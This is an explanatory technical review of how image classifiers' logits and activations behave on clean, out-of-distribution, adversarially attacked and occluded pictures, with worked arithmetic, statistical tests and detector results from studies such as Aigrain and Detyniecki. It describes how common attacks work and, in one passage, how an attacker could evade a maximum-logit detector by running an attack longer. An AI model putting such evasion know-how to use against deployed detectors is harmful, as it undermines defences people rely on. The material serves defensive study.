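# How logits and activations differ across clean, out-of-distribution, adversarial and occluded inputs

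## Logits, activations and four kinds of input

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Most are neural networks, which apply a long series of simple arithmetic operations to the picture. The constants in these operations, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. The network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the prediction.

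A classifier assigns a class to any image, even one unlike those it was trained to recognize. A digit classifier given static noise still returns a digit, sometimes with high confidence. An attacker can change the prediction by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. A sticker or a stray hand can also cause errors, with no attacker involved. Researchers have compared the logits and activations on such images with those on ordinary ones, partly to build detectors that flag bad inputs and partly to learn how attacks work. There are two rival accounts of how attacks work. In one, the attack raises the logit of the wrong class until it is the highest (promotion). In the other, it lowers the logits of competing classes (suppression). Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) suggested in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* that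 suppression might be easier.

### From picture to probabilities

The network in that paper classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images. The first layer slides 32 filters, each 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. At every position, a filter multiplies the nine pixels under it by nine weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. This produces 32 grids of activations, called channels. A large activation means that this part of the image resembles the filter's pattern. Four more layers each apply filters to the previous layer's channels, and two pooling steps along the way keep only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block. The result is 128 channels of 6 × 6 numbers. Another layer reduces these 4,608 numbers to 128, which form the penultimate feature vector, h.

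The last layer turns h into logits. Each class k has its own weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ, the bias, and its logit is

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The dot stands for multiplying each feature by the matching weight and adding up the products. The result is large when h is long and points in the same direction as wₖ. The length of h is the feature norm. Ignoring biases, doubling h doubles every logit and every gap between logits.

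Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, often serves as the classifier's confidence.

Most studies summarise each picture's logits by their maximum, mean or minimum. A fourth choice is the energy, E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zⱼ is the logit for class j. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) proposed treating −E as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical the picture is. The largest logit dominates the sum, so −E is close to the maximum logit. With ten classes, it exceeds the maximum by at most log 10, about 2.3.

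The maximum logit can fall while the mean logit rises. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. The maximum logit averaged 9.02 on clean photographs and 5.51 on house numbers, while the other nine logits averaged −0.12 and 0.84, respectively. The mean of all ten logits was therefore 0.79 on the clean photographs and 1.31 on the house numbers. A report that logits were lower is not very informative unless it specifies the statistic. Logit levels also aren't comparable across networks. A version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, had an average maximum logit of 30.82 on its own clean images.

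### What softmax discards

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant c to every logit does not change them. Each exponential in the numerator and denominator is multiplied by exp(c), which cancels. For example, the logits (12, 4, −8) and (1012, 1004, 992) give identical probabilities. However, the maximum, mean and minimum logit all rise by c, and the energy falls by c.

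This matters for the two accounts of attacks. Suppose a clean picture has logits (12, 4, −8), so the model predicts class 1, and an attacker wants it to predict class 2. One attack raises the second logit by 10, and another lowers the first by 10.

| | Logits | Winner and its probability | Maximum | Mean | Minimum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (12, 4, −8) | class 1, 0.9997 | 12 | 2.67 | −8 | −12.00 |
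| Promotion | (12, 14, −8) | class 2, 0.88 | 14 | 6.00 | −8 | −14.13 |
| Suppression | (2, 4, −8) | class 2, 0.88 | 4 | −0.67 | −8 | −4.13 |

The two attacks look the same if we compare only their winning probabilities, but their logits are far apart, because one attack raises a logit above its clean value and the other lowers one below it. The suppression attack here lowers only the true class's logit. If it also lowered the third logit by 10, the result would be (2, 4, −18), which is the promoted vector with 10 subtracted from every logit. All three probabilities would then match exactly, and no detector that uses only probabilities could distinguish the two attacks.

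Real pictures show the same effect. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares a CIFAR-10 photograph with a picture of a house number. A classifier's confidence was 1.0 on the photograph and 0.99 on the house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The paper explains this by showing that the log of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit plus the energy. Clean pictures tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy than other pictures, so much of the difference cancels when the two are added.

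Softmax also loses information when it saturates. Once the top logit exceeds the others by about 17, a 32-bit computation rounds its probability to exactly 1, and raising the logit further doesn't change the output. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) made three adversarial versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. The network classified all three as a radio with confidence 1, although their logits differed vastly.

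Early results suggested that the discarded level is useful. In 2020 Liu and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over six datasets of out-of-distribution images, the threshold on maximum softmax probability accepted 51% of the images, while the threshold on the energy score accepted 33%. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reported that the maximum logit beat the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet, the usual thousand-class benchmark, and recommended it as the new baseline.

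Raw logits did less well in a 2025 comparison by Liang and colleagues, which used AUROC, the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random foreign one. For a standard ImageNet network, the average results were close: 84.6% for the maximum softmax probability, 84.3% for the maximum logit and 84.0% for energy. For CLIP, softmax was clearly better, at 90.7% against 83.8% and 79.7%. The average logits suggest a reason. From clean images to pictures of textures, CLIP's maximum logit fell from 30.82 to 28.72, while its other logits rose from 17.32 to 18.94. Softmax depends on the gaps between logits, so both changes help it separate the two kinds of image. The maximum logit reflects only the fall, and in the energy the two changes partly cancel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the top-ranked logits that help detection vary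 from model to model, and proposed selecting them for each one.

Training does little to set the overall level of the logits. The usual training loss is minus the log of the probability of the correct class, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in the last layer, the loss therefore never changes the sum of each feature's weights across all classes under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Only weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, changes that sum, driving it exponentially towards zero. Measurements on a full-size network closely matched the paper's formula.

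The mean logit equals these sums multiplied by the features and divided by the number of classes, plus the mean bias, which follows the same rule. After long training with strong weight decay, the logits of any picture therefore add up to almost zero, whether or not the picture is clean. Pure promotion is impossible in such a network, since one logit can rise only if others fall. With weak weight decay, the mean logit still depends partly on the random starting weights. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay constant of 0.0001, the formula leaves two-thirds of the original sum after 40,000 steps. The result does not cover training methods that rescale each weight's update separately, such as RMSprop, which Aigrain and Detyniecki used. Two studies could therefore disagree about mean logits simply because they trained their networks differently.

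### The four kinds of input

A clean input is an unmodified image from the same distribution as the training data, normally a test image that the network was not trained on.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Liang and colleagues use a strict definition, under which the input's true label is not one of the classifier's classes. An image of a house number is OOD in this sense for a network trained only on animals and vehicles. The term is also used more widely for familiar classes from a new source, such as pencil sketches of dogs given to a network trained on photographs of dogs. Random noise is OOD under either definition because it has no class.

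An adversarial input is one deliberately altered to cause an error. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which the altered picture x′ lies within a small distance ε of the original x but the predicted class differs. The attacker may aim for any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

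An occluded input has part of its content covered, without the covering being optimised to fool the network. Aigrain and Detyniecki pasted black squares of 7 × 7 pixels, a sixteenth of the area, onto test digits and kept only the pictures that the network then misclassified. They filtered their attacked pictures in the same way. This is reasonable for studying error detection, but averages over the filtered pictures describe only successful occlusions and attacks, which may differ from typical ones.

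Five attacks recur in this literature, and each has a simple objective:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises the loss in a single step, changing each pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases it.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) raises the loss over many smaller steps while keeping every pixel within a fixed bound of its original value.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the loss repeatedly too, and after each step pulls the picture back into an allowed region around the original, for which Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, use a ball of fixed radius.
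- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that carries the picture just across the nearest boundary between classes.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that puts the target's logit ahead of the runner-up by a chosen margin.

The first three also have targeted versions, which lower the loss for the chosen class.

None of these objectives depends on the overall level of the logits. In the worked example, the promoted and suppressed pictures have the same true-class loss, 2.13, and the same margin, 2, so they are equally good attacks by either measure. More generally, the slope of the loss with respect to each wrong class's logit is that class's probability, and for the correct class it is the probability minus one. These slopes sum to zero, so if the logits could move freely, the fastest way to raise the loss would be to lower the correct logit and raise the wrong-class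 logits by the same total amount. But the logits can't move freely, because every pixel feeds shared features and every feature feeds all the logits. Whether a real attack ends in promotion or suppression therefore depends on the network and has to be measured. The attacker's choice of loss can also affect the final energy.

The point at which an attack stops also affects the logits. DeepFool stops almost on the decision boundary, where the top two logits are nearly equal, while Ozbulak and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with a logit margin of 40. Differences in maximum logit between those two attacks are therefore largely due to their settings.

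### Comparing groups and judging single inputs

Nearly every experiment in this field compares two sets of numbers, such as the maximum logits of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, to test whether they differ.

Student's t-test compares the means. For two groups of equal size n, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

The p-value is the chance of getting a t at least this far from zero if the true means were equal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. It calculates the share of each group that falls below every threshold, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares at any threshold. It can detect a change in spread or shape even when the mean is unchanged.

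The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the values. It compares every member of one group with every member of the other, and U is the number of pairs in which the first is larger, with ties counted as half. If three clean pictures have maximum logits of 16, 14 and 9, and three attacked ones have 12, 8 and 7, the clean picture has the larger logit in 8 of the 9 pairs, so U is 8. Replacing the 16 with 500 would leave U unchanged but strongly affect the t-test. The Mann–Whitney test is a test of medians, as people often describe it, only if the two distributions have the same shape. When Rahnama and Tseng compared the pixel changes that PGD made on different pictures, they first argued that the shapes were alike, then ran both tests. Neither found a significant difference (p-values between 0.55 and 0.70), but a high p-value is only weak evidence that two groups are the same.

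The t-test in this form and the Mann–Whitney test both assume independent groups. But attacked pictures are usually made from the same clean pictures they are compared with, so a paired test, which is based on the change within each picture, is a better fit.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the Mann–Whitney statistic U divided by the number of pairs. Hanley and McNeil showed this equivalence in 1982, according to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to clinical diagnosis. In the small example, the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of abnormal inputs flagged) against the false positive rate (the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged) across all possible thresholds. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no separation.

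An AUROC below 0.5 is also informative, since it means that the score ranks most pairs in the wrong order. Grathwohl and colleagues tested Glow, a model that estimates how probable a picture is, after training it on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC against pictures of house numbers was 0.05, which means it rated the house number as more probable than the CIFAR-10 picture in 95 out of 100 pairs.

Papers differ on which group counts as positive. Liu and colleagues treat clean images as the positives, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector accepts as clean when it wrongly rejects 5% of clean ones. Their results also show that AUROC alone can be misleading. When the out-of-distribution images were house numbers, replacing softmax confidence with energy improved the false positive rate from 48% to 36% but slightly worsened AUROC,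 from 91.9% to 91.0%.

A difference in average logits can be statistically significant but too small to reliably detect attacks on individual pictures. Aigrain and Detyniecki measured maximum logits of 16.5 ± 5.0 on clean digits and 10.8 ± 5.2 on digits attacked with BIM. If the spreads are standard deviations, then with 1,000 pictures in each group t is about 25 and the p-value is effectively zero. But if both distributions are normal, the AUROC for telling attacked pictures from clean ones is only about 0.79. A threshold halfway between the means misses 29% of the attacked digits and flags 28% of the clean ones. A threshold high enough to catch 95% of the attacked digits also flags 72% of the clean ones, which is too many for practical use.

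More data does not reduce the overlap between the groups, which is a property of the pictures and the network. AUROC therefore settles at a fixed value as the groups get larger. The value of t keeps growing with the square root of the group size, so almost any real difference becomes significant in a large enough experiment. Judging several inputs together does help, if they are all of one kind. The average maximum logit of 25 independent pictures varies only a fifth as much as that of one, so clean batches would come out at 16.5 ± 1.0 and attacked batches at 10.8 ± 1.04, and hardly any would overlap.

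## Logits for clean, foreign, attacked and occluded digits

In 2019, Aigrain and Detyniecki ran all four kinds of input through a single network, so differences in training can't explain the differences between their groups. They trained the digit classifier described above for 30 passes through the training set, on digits they had slightly rotated, zoomed and shifted. It reached 99.65% accuracy on the test set, or about 35 mistakes in 10,000 digits. That was too few to study, so they created more with the black 7 × 7 squares.

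They credit the idea to DeVries and Taylor's *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), which trained classifiers with a second output that estimates the chance of being right. A large network soon classifies every training picture correctly, which leaves no mistakes for the second output to learn from, so DeVries and Taylor masked random regions of the training pictures to make the network continue to make mistakes.

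MNIST digits are white on a black background, so a black square placed over one is visible only where it covers part of a stroke. An 8 that loses its upper right side looks much like a 6.

The foreign pictures came in four sets: noise with normally distributed pixels, noise with uniformly distributed pixels, CIFAR-10 photographs, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Aigrain and Detyniecki made three sets of attacked digits, using FGSM, BIM and DeepFool from CleverHans, a public library of attacks. They don't report the size of the perturbations or the number of steps.

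Each picture's ten logits were averaged, using 1,000 pictures from each set. Correctly classified clean digits had the highest averages (t-test, p < 0.0001 against every other set). They also had the highest maximum logits, at 16.5 ± 5.0, compared with 10.8 ± 5.2 for digits attacked with BIM, 8.8 ± 2.6 with FGSM and 3.4 ± 2.3 with DeepFool. Minimum logits followed the same pattern.

### Did the attacks push the other classes down?

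Low logits on noise and clothing are unsurprising, since such pictures contain few of the patterns that the network's filters respond to. Low logits on attacked digits are more surprising, because an attack is meant to produce a convincing wrong answer. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggested that, to maximise the softmax value of a target class, it may be easier to lower the logits of the other classes than to raise the target's. They cited the low maximum logits in support.

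A low maximum fits that explanation, but it does not show which logits changed. Take two made-up sevens, with logits for the classes 7, 1 and 4. The first starts at (16.5, 4, −2) and the second at (16.5, 10.8, −2). An attack changes both to (6, 10.8, −7), so the network classifies both as 1. In both cases the maximum falls from 16.5 to 10.8, and the mean and minimum fall too. But the attack raised the target's logit by 6.8 on the first digit, while on the second it left the target's logit unchanged and lowered the other two. Distinguishing the two cases requires the target's logit on the clean digit, and the paper reports only summary statistics for each group.

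The lower mean is somewhat better evidence. If a digit's ten logits have a smaller sum after an attack, the total decrease must have been larger than the total increase. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering the other logits helps the attacker only if they fall relative to the target logit.

DeepFool had by far the lowest maximum logit, but it is the weakest evidence of the three because the attack stops when the top two logits are almost equal. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an attack that approximates the logits at each step as linear functions of the pixels, finds the nearest boundary with another class, and moves the image straight towards it. After reaching the boundary, the attack enlarges the whole perturbation by only 2%.

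We can work out roughly where those two logits should meet. Let gₜ and gₐ be the slopes of the true class's logit and the new class's logit with respect to the pixels, and let D be the gap between the two logits. In the linear approximation, the step to the boundary is

r = D (gₐ − gₜ) / ‖gₐ − gₜ‖²

DeepFool's perturbation r changes the new class's logit by r · gₐ and the true class's by r · gₜ, where gₐ and gₜ are the gradients of the two logits. If the gradients have the same length, the new class's logit rises by D/2 and the true class's falls by D/2, where D is the original gap between them. So DeepFool lowers the maximum logit by half the gap even when raising one logit is as easy as lowering the other.

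On the digits, the average maximum logit was 13.1 lower after DeepFool. If the true class's logit fell as much as the new class's rose, the average runner-up on clean digits would have been about −9.7. A higher runner-up would mean that the true class fell further than the new class rose, which would be some evidence for suppression. The paper doesn't report the runner-up's logit.

The maximum logit may instead mostly reflect how far an attack continues after the label has changed, as the order of the three attacks suggests. DeepFool stops soonest and has the lowest maximum, followed by single-step FGSM and then many-step BIM. When Ozbulak and colleagues kept optimising targeted attacks well after they had succeeded, the top logit ended above that of any clean picture, on both MNIST and photographs. The mean can rise too, as it did for most ImageNet pictures under PGD in *Defending Adversarial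 Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019).

The comparison also has a selection problem, because the attacked digits include only those that fooled the network. Attacks succeed more easily on digits close to a decision boundary, and those digits probably had lower maximum logits before the attack. FGSM may therefore not account for all of the difference between 16.5 and 8.8.

*Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (Xuan, Zhu and Li, 2023) compares each CIFAR-10 picture with its own original after a 20-step PGD attack. It also includes only successful attacks, but because each picture serves as its own control, selection couldn't by itself create a change in the logits. In 99.69% of cases, the true class's logit fell more than any other. The logit of the class predicted after the attack rose, and the other eight hardly changed.

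On this network, the attack lowered the logit of one competitor, the true class, and raised the target's, which differs from what Aigrain and Detyniecki proposed. Xuan and colleagues allow for successful attacks in which the target's logit stays level or falls while the true class's falls further, and for rare ones in which the true class's logit doesn't fall at all. They attribute the usual pattern to the greedy way attacks optimise.

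The pattern was regular enough to help undo attacks. Xuan and colleagues passed attacked pictures through a denoising network, then chose the class whose logit had recovered the most instead of the class with the highest logit. Under PGD, the undefended classifier got 0% of the pictures right, denoising alone raised this to 18%, and also choosing by recovery raised it to 70%. The largest recovery would have been a poor guide to the true class if the attack had lowered many classes' logits about equally.

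### An earlier version of the idea, on ImageNet

The suppression idea predates the digit experiment. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) attacked a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on 4,000 ImageNet photographs. They used L-BFGS, an optimisation routine, to search for a small perturbation that would lead to a chosen wrong class. An average of one class per clean photograph had a raw score above 20, compared with 0.01 per attacked photograph, which means that about one attacked photograph in a hundred had any class above 20.

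Softmax still gave the wrong class a probability of more than 90%. Li and Li concluded that the attack had reduced the scores of all the other classes "even more" than the winning score.

The arithmetic supports part of this. The odds of the top class against all the other classes together are exp(z_max) divided by the sum of the exponentials of the other logits. If the attacked picture has a lower top logit than the clean photograph but its top class has a higher probability, that sum, which measures the competition from the other classes, must have shrunk by a larger factor than exp(z_max) did.

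The highest-scoring class changes between the clean and attacked images. Before the attack, the class that ends up on top scored below another class, perhaps far below, so its score may have risen a lot even if the new maximum is modest. Li and Li's counts show that the top score fell, which matches the digit result on a larger network and with a different attack. Neither the counts nor the digit averages show whether the target class's own score rose or fell.

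### How well the maximum logit separates single digits

The calculation that gave an AUROC of about 0.79 for BIM also works for the other two attacks. The maximum logits in the table come from Aigrain and Detyniecki, and the other columns are calculated from them by treating the ± figures as standard deviations of normal distributions.

| Digits | Maximum logit | t against clean, 1,000 of each | AUROC against clean | Clean digits flagged when catching 95% of attacked ones |
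|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.5 ± 5.0 | – | – | – |
| BIM | 10.8 ± 5.2 | 25 | 0.79 | 72% |
| FGSM | 8.8 ± 2.6 | 43 | 0.91 | 25% |
| DeepFool | 3.4 ± 2.3 | 75 | 0.99 | 3% |

All three differences are highly significant, but only the DeepFool difference would make a decent detector on its own. Even the 25% false alarm rate for FGSM is far too high for most purposes.

With the same means and spreads, about 30 digits of each kind would have been enough to reach a p-value below 0.0001 for BIM. But about one BIM digit in seven would have a maximum logit above the clean average, and a threshold that catches those would also flag more than half of the clean digits.

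This statistic is best at separating the attacks that stop earliest. An attacker could evade it by running the attack longer, until the maximum logit was back in the normal range.

### A detector trained on the logits

A detector can use all the logits rather than one statistic. Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a small network, Introspection-Net, on a classifier's ten logits to output 1 when the classifier's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Introspection-Net has three layers of 128 units and requires no change to the classifier.

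The training data consisted of 5,000 clean pictures and 700 from each of the eight abnormal sets, and a tenth of it was held back for validation. The test data had 2,000 pictures from each set. A second experiment repeated the procedure on a larger classifier for CIFAR-10, a Wide Residual Network. It used attacked and covered CIFAR-10 pictures, and MNIST was one of the foreign sets.

They compared it with two existing methods. One is the softmax baseline from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which flags a picture when its maximum softmax probability is low. The other, the Trust Score, uses distances to the nearest training examples. These are the AUROCs, in percent, for softmax and Introspection-Net:

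| Abnormal pictures | Digits: softmax | Digits: Introspection-Net | CIFAR-10: softmax | CIFAR-10: Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 86.3 | 87.8 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| BIM | 76.0 | 95.8 | 14.4 | 97.9 |
| FGSM | 85.6 | 97.9 | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| DeepFool | 98.1 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 89.0 |
| Normal noise | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 99.9 |
| Uniform noise | 21.2 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 99.9 |
| The other dataset (CIFAR-10 or MNIST) | 98.4 | 99.9 | 92.6 | 99.7 |
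| Fashion-MNIST | 93.7 | 99.8 | 92.4 | 99.1 |

Detection of the foreign pictures was nearly perfect. The digit classifier was usually more confident about noise than about real digits, so softmax scored far below 50 on noise, while Introspection-Net separated noise from real digits perfectly.

The most striking result is for BIM on CIFAR-10, where Introspection-Net reached an AUROC of 97.9, compared with 14.4 for the softmax baseline and 56.1 for the Trust Score. Some of the gain over softmax is less impressive because softmax ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Flagging the most confident pictures instead of the least confident would have scored 85.6 without using logits. That rule would fail on DeepFool, whose pictures have low confidence, so it wouldn't be useful as a general detector. But Introspection-Net also learned from labelled BIM pictures, which the softmax baseline did not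 have.

This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the logits and how much from the training. On the digits, by the calculation above, the maximum logit alone would score about 79 on BIM, only slightly better than softmax at 76.0. Most of the improvement to 95.8 must therefore come from the other nine logits, from the training on examples, or from both. Training the same small network on softmax probabilities would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't include it.

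Introspection-Net was weakest on occluded pictures, where it beat softmax by only 1.5 points on digits and 2.2 on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, it accepted 35.8% of the occluded digits and 75.4% of the occluded CIFAR-10 pictures. One likely reason is that most of an occluded picture is unchanged, and what remains can be a reasonable example of the wrong class. For example, if covering part of an 8 turns it into a 6, its logits should be those of a 6. Errors on occluded pictures are also the closest to the ordinary mistakes of a deployed classifier, so this result is important even though it takes up only one row of the table.

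DeepFool on CIFAR-10 is the only row where softmax had the higher AUROC. The attack leaves the top two classes almost tied, and the average maximum softmax probability on its pictures was 54.0%, compared with 94.8% on correctly classified pictures. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) pointed out that attacks which stop at around 50% probability are easy to spot this way. It also showed that an attacker can aim for a typical softmax distribution instead, but that this makes the change to the picture more visible.

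The same split between the two attacks appears in newer classifiers. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) tested softmax confidence on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, using VGG16, an older convolutional design, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes a picture as a grid of patches. Softmax confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 on VGG16 and 0.93 on ViT-B/16 against DeepFool, but 0.51 and 0.56 against BIM, little better than guessing.

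### Abnormal pictures the detector has not met

Aigrain and Detyniecki wrote that one of the main drawbacks of their detector is that it needs examples of each kind of misclassification. Every test set in their experiment had a matching training set, with the same attack or the same source of foreign pictures. The scores therefore measure detection when the defender already knows what kind of input to expect. They hoped that later work would need only clean logits.

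Capelli and colleagues found that a trained detector can fail badly on inputs unlike its training examples. They tested the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a picture's activations lie from those of the training classes at several layers. A small regression, fitted to examples, combines the layers into one score. On ViT-B/16, the detector's AUROC against photographs of places was 0.99 when they fitted the regression to other photographs of places, but 0.03 when they fitted it to house numbers. On VGG16, the same change made no difference.

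Performance dropped less when the attack changed. Capelli and colleagues tested the detector on each of four attacks (BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner) after fitting it to the other three. The AUROC was at most 0.11 lower on VGG16 and 0.03 lower on ViT-B/16 than when the detector was fitted to the attack it was tested on. But some scores were poor even when the detector was fitted to the same attack, such as 0.65 against Carlini–Wagner on VGG16.

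*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) describes a detector quite similar to Introspection-Net that also transferred between attacks. It uses CLIP-style models, which score how well a picture matches a piece of text. The detector scores each picture against a fixed set of general text prompts, separate from the class names that the attacker targets, and feeds summaries of the scores to a small trained network. The summaries cover the average and spread of the scores within groups of related prompts, how far the scores are from those of clean pictures, and how much they change when the picture is slightly altered. The detector performed best on attacks from its training set and kept much of its performance on attacks it had not seen.

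## Why out-of-distribution images usually produce weaker activations

The low logits that Aigrain and Detyniecki measured on noise and clothing are typical of foreign images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer a detailed explanation. They found that a network's output tends towards one fixed answer as its inputs move away from the training data. This answer, the optimal constant solution, is the best output for a network that ignores its input:

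f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the label of training example i, N is the number of examples and L is the loss. For a classifier with the usual loss, f* gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, such as 10% for each of ten equally common classes. A classifier therefore becomes less confident as its output approaches f*. This conflicts with the common belief that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are often confidently wrong.

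### The drift towards a constant answer

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. Their shifted test sets included sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, skin photographs from patients in other countries, and CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise or blur. The classes mostly stayed the same while their appearance changed, so these inputs are out-of-distribution in the wider sense.

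The researchers measured how foreign each image test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its pictures from the training pictures. The classifier's average confidence on the test set was 0.5 if the two sets were indistinguishable and 1 if they were perfectly separable. This scale is imperfect, since a test set made up of one unusual kind of training picture can score as foreign even if the network handles it well.

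As this score rose, the outputs moved closer to the constant solution. The trend held for three different losses, and for both convolutional networks and a transformer that classified the reviews. Some of the networks predicted a number together with a standard deviation, and their standard deviations grew on out-of-distribution inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero. This growth matches the constant solution, which has a large standard deviation because a guess made without the input has a large error.

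The drift can be useful if the constant solution is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. Guessing a class blindly earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the constant solution is to abstain. The network abstained more often as they added noise to the pictures.

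### How trained layers shrink unfamiliar activations

A layer multiplies the incoming activations φ by a weight matrix W, adds a bias b and sets negative results to zero. After training, the matrix stretches or preserves vectors in only a few directions and shrinks them in the others, which makes it approximately low-rank. Activations from training images lie mostly in those few directions. Activations from out-of-distribution images lie partly outside them, so each layer shortens them.

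For example, suppose every layer preserves one direction and multiplies all the others by 0.1. A clean image and an out-of-distribution image both start with activations of length 10. The preserved direction holds 95% of the squared length for the clean image and 30% for the out-of-distribution one. Ignoring biases, the lengths after one layer are 9.7 and 5.5. If the shares are the same at the next two layers, the lengths after three layers are 9.3 and 1.7.

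Shorter feature vectors produce smaller gaps between the logits. If a clean image has a top logit of 8 and nine other logits of 0, its top class has a probability of 0.997. Features that point the same way but have a length of only 1.7 would give a top logit of about 1.5 and a probability of about 0.33. As the features approach zero, every logit approaches its bias. With ten classes and no biases, the maximum logit therefore tends to 0 and the energy to −2.3 for any image.

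Kang and colleagues checked each step of this account on a small MNIST network with rotated digits and a CIFAR-10 network with noisy pictures:

- They compared the average of ‖Wφ‖² on shifted and training images. In the later layers it fell steadily as rotation or noise increased, and the effect grew from layer to layer.
- They measured the share of φ's squared length that lay in the main directions of the next weight matrix. This share also fell.
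- They set the activations at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases determined the output. The result was close to the optimal constant solution.

The same trends appeared in a larger ImageNet network tested on sketches and renditions. They also appeared in networks that used batch normalisation or layer normalisation, two common ways of rescaling activations, and in networks that used neither.

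The paper also proves a version of the argument for a simplified case, in which a deep ReLU network with two classes and no biases is trained in very small steps. ReLU sets negative values to zero. This training favours the smallest weights that still classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin. In a deep, wide network with such weights, each layer passes on almost nothing except the part of its input along a single direction. Training images must keep large activations through every layer to reach the margin. If another image has almost no component along that direction at any layer, the network's output is near zero.

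If the last layer has a bias, training makes it proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore matches the constant solution only if those examples have the same class balance as the whole training set. The theorem also does not show that out-of-distribution images have little component along the preserved direction. The evidence for that comes from the measurements.

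### Where the drift fails

Kang and colleagues report an exception. When they attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM, the adversarial digits had larger activations than clean ones at every layer, and their outputs were further from the constant solution. They suggest that the attack makes the activations align better with the weights. Unlike noise or a new drawing style, the attack uses the network's gradients to choose how to change the pixels, so even a small change can have this effect.

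This result is hard to reconcile with Aigrain and Detyniecki's FGSM digits, whose maximum logits were about half the clean average. The networks differed, and Aigrain and Detyniecki kept only successful attacks, which may have favored digits whose activations were already weak.

The second exception arose without an attacker, in a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Its activations weakened when the faces were blurred, as expected. But impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, increased both the activations and the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues guess that the network used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy images were unfamiliar but contained a lot of a feature the network had learned to detect.

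### Missing features or new ones?

The face example fits *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022), which argues that images of new classes produce a low maximum logit mainly because they lack familiar features, not because the network responds to new ones. A network trained on cars and dogs has no detectors for the parts of an octopus, and an octopus activates few of the detectors the network does have.

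Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. On average, pictures of the six known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, compared with 6 for the four new classes. Fewer strong features mean a shorter feature vector, and other groups had already reported shorter vectors for new classes.

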